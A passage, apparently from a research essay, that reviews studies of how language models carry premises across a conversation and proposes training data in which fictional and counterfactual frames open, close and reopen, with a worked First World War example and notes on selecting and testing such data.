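| Chen and colleagues (Intent-OPSD) | Following a change the user accepted | Accuracy rose from 40.96% to 50.93% |
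| Chen, Wu and Leskovec | Solving tasks given in one message | Little change in four models, a loss in the smallest |
| Zheng and colleagues | Solving tasks given in one message | Almost no change |
| Nam and colleagues | None reported for correct suggestions | Unknown |
| Abouzahra | Keeping supported actions and resuming stopped ones | Good with alternative support, poor with independent permissions |

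The result for accepted changes is the most useful of these, since it makes it unlikely that Intent-OPSD taught models to ignore whatever a user proposes. But a supposition is only temporary, and a model could become very good at recognising accepted and rejected changes while still treating every supposition as one or the other. It would then either refuse to calculate at 3% or use 3% in the real budget.

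### The missing training data

What developers lack is a collection of fictional and counterfactual frames that open, close and reopen, with a known right answer at each point. A conversation about an invented history could run like this:

| User's message | Frame | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| "In my story, the First World War ends in 1916. The hero was born in 1896. What age does he turn that year?" | Open | 20 |
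| "For my homework, what year did the fighting on the Western Front end?" | Closed | 1918 |
| "Back to the story. What age does he turn in the year the war ends?" | Reopened | 20 |

A model that drops the story's 1916 date too completely will wrongly answer 22 to the last question, and a model that never drops it will get the homework question wrong. Matched versions of the conversation would leave out the story, change its date to 1917, or have the user abandon it for good.

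Intent-OPSD could use such data if, for suppositions, its teacher's message depended on the question being asked instead of on whether the user accepted or rejected a proposal. The teacher would receive the homework question alone, and the story questions with the invented date and the hero's year of birth. The training would also have to score the student's answer at every step, whereas Intent-OPSD scores only the last one. MAIGO has shown that training on intermediate replies can help.

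Choosing the examples would be harder than for arithmetic. Intent-OPSD keeps only tasks that the teacher can solve in both versions, which left 201 of 381 database tasks for Qwen3-8B. Yamin and colleagues found that models did worst on premises that contradict facts they have learned, so the same rule would tend to discard the counterfactuals on which a student model most needs training. A developer might need a stronger teacher or human-written answers for those cases.

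Ten pages into a long story, the assistant has invented many of the facts that hold in it, and a one-paragraph message to the teacher would leave most of them out. The teacher may need the whole story to answer questions inside it, but none of it to answer questions about the real world. The student's work is also harder to check, because a program can verify a date but can't tell whether the fiction has influenced the tone of an essay on the real war or the causes it gives.

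The data should include a few questions that fit either frame, where the right response is to ask for clarification. There should be only a few because Li, Chen and colleagues found that too much training on abstaining left a small model almost unable to solve problems. Some sincere questions should come in a new chat that has a saved note about the story, because a model trained only on single conversations may not recognise the premise in a saved note.

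Developers should reserve entire kinds of frame for testing, because a model that learns to drop a withdrawn premise about interest rates might still fail on invented histories or role-play. *Found in Conversation* gives some reason for caution, because its models trained on mathematics and then briefly on 45 to 201 more examples before the researchers tested them on software tools and databases.

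A few hundred well-matched suppositions would be enough for a first experiment, since Intent-OPSD used between 201 and 455 tasks for each combination of model and subject, with four versions of each task. The same design could supply a separate test set for measuring carryover and frame use before and after training.
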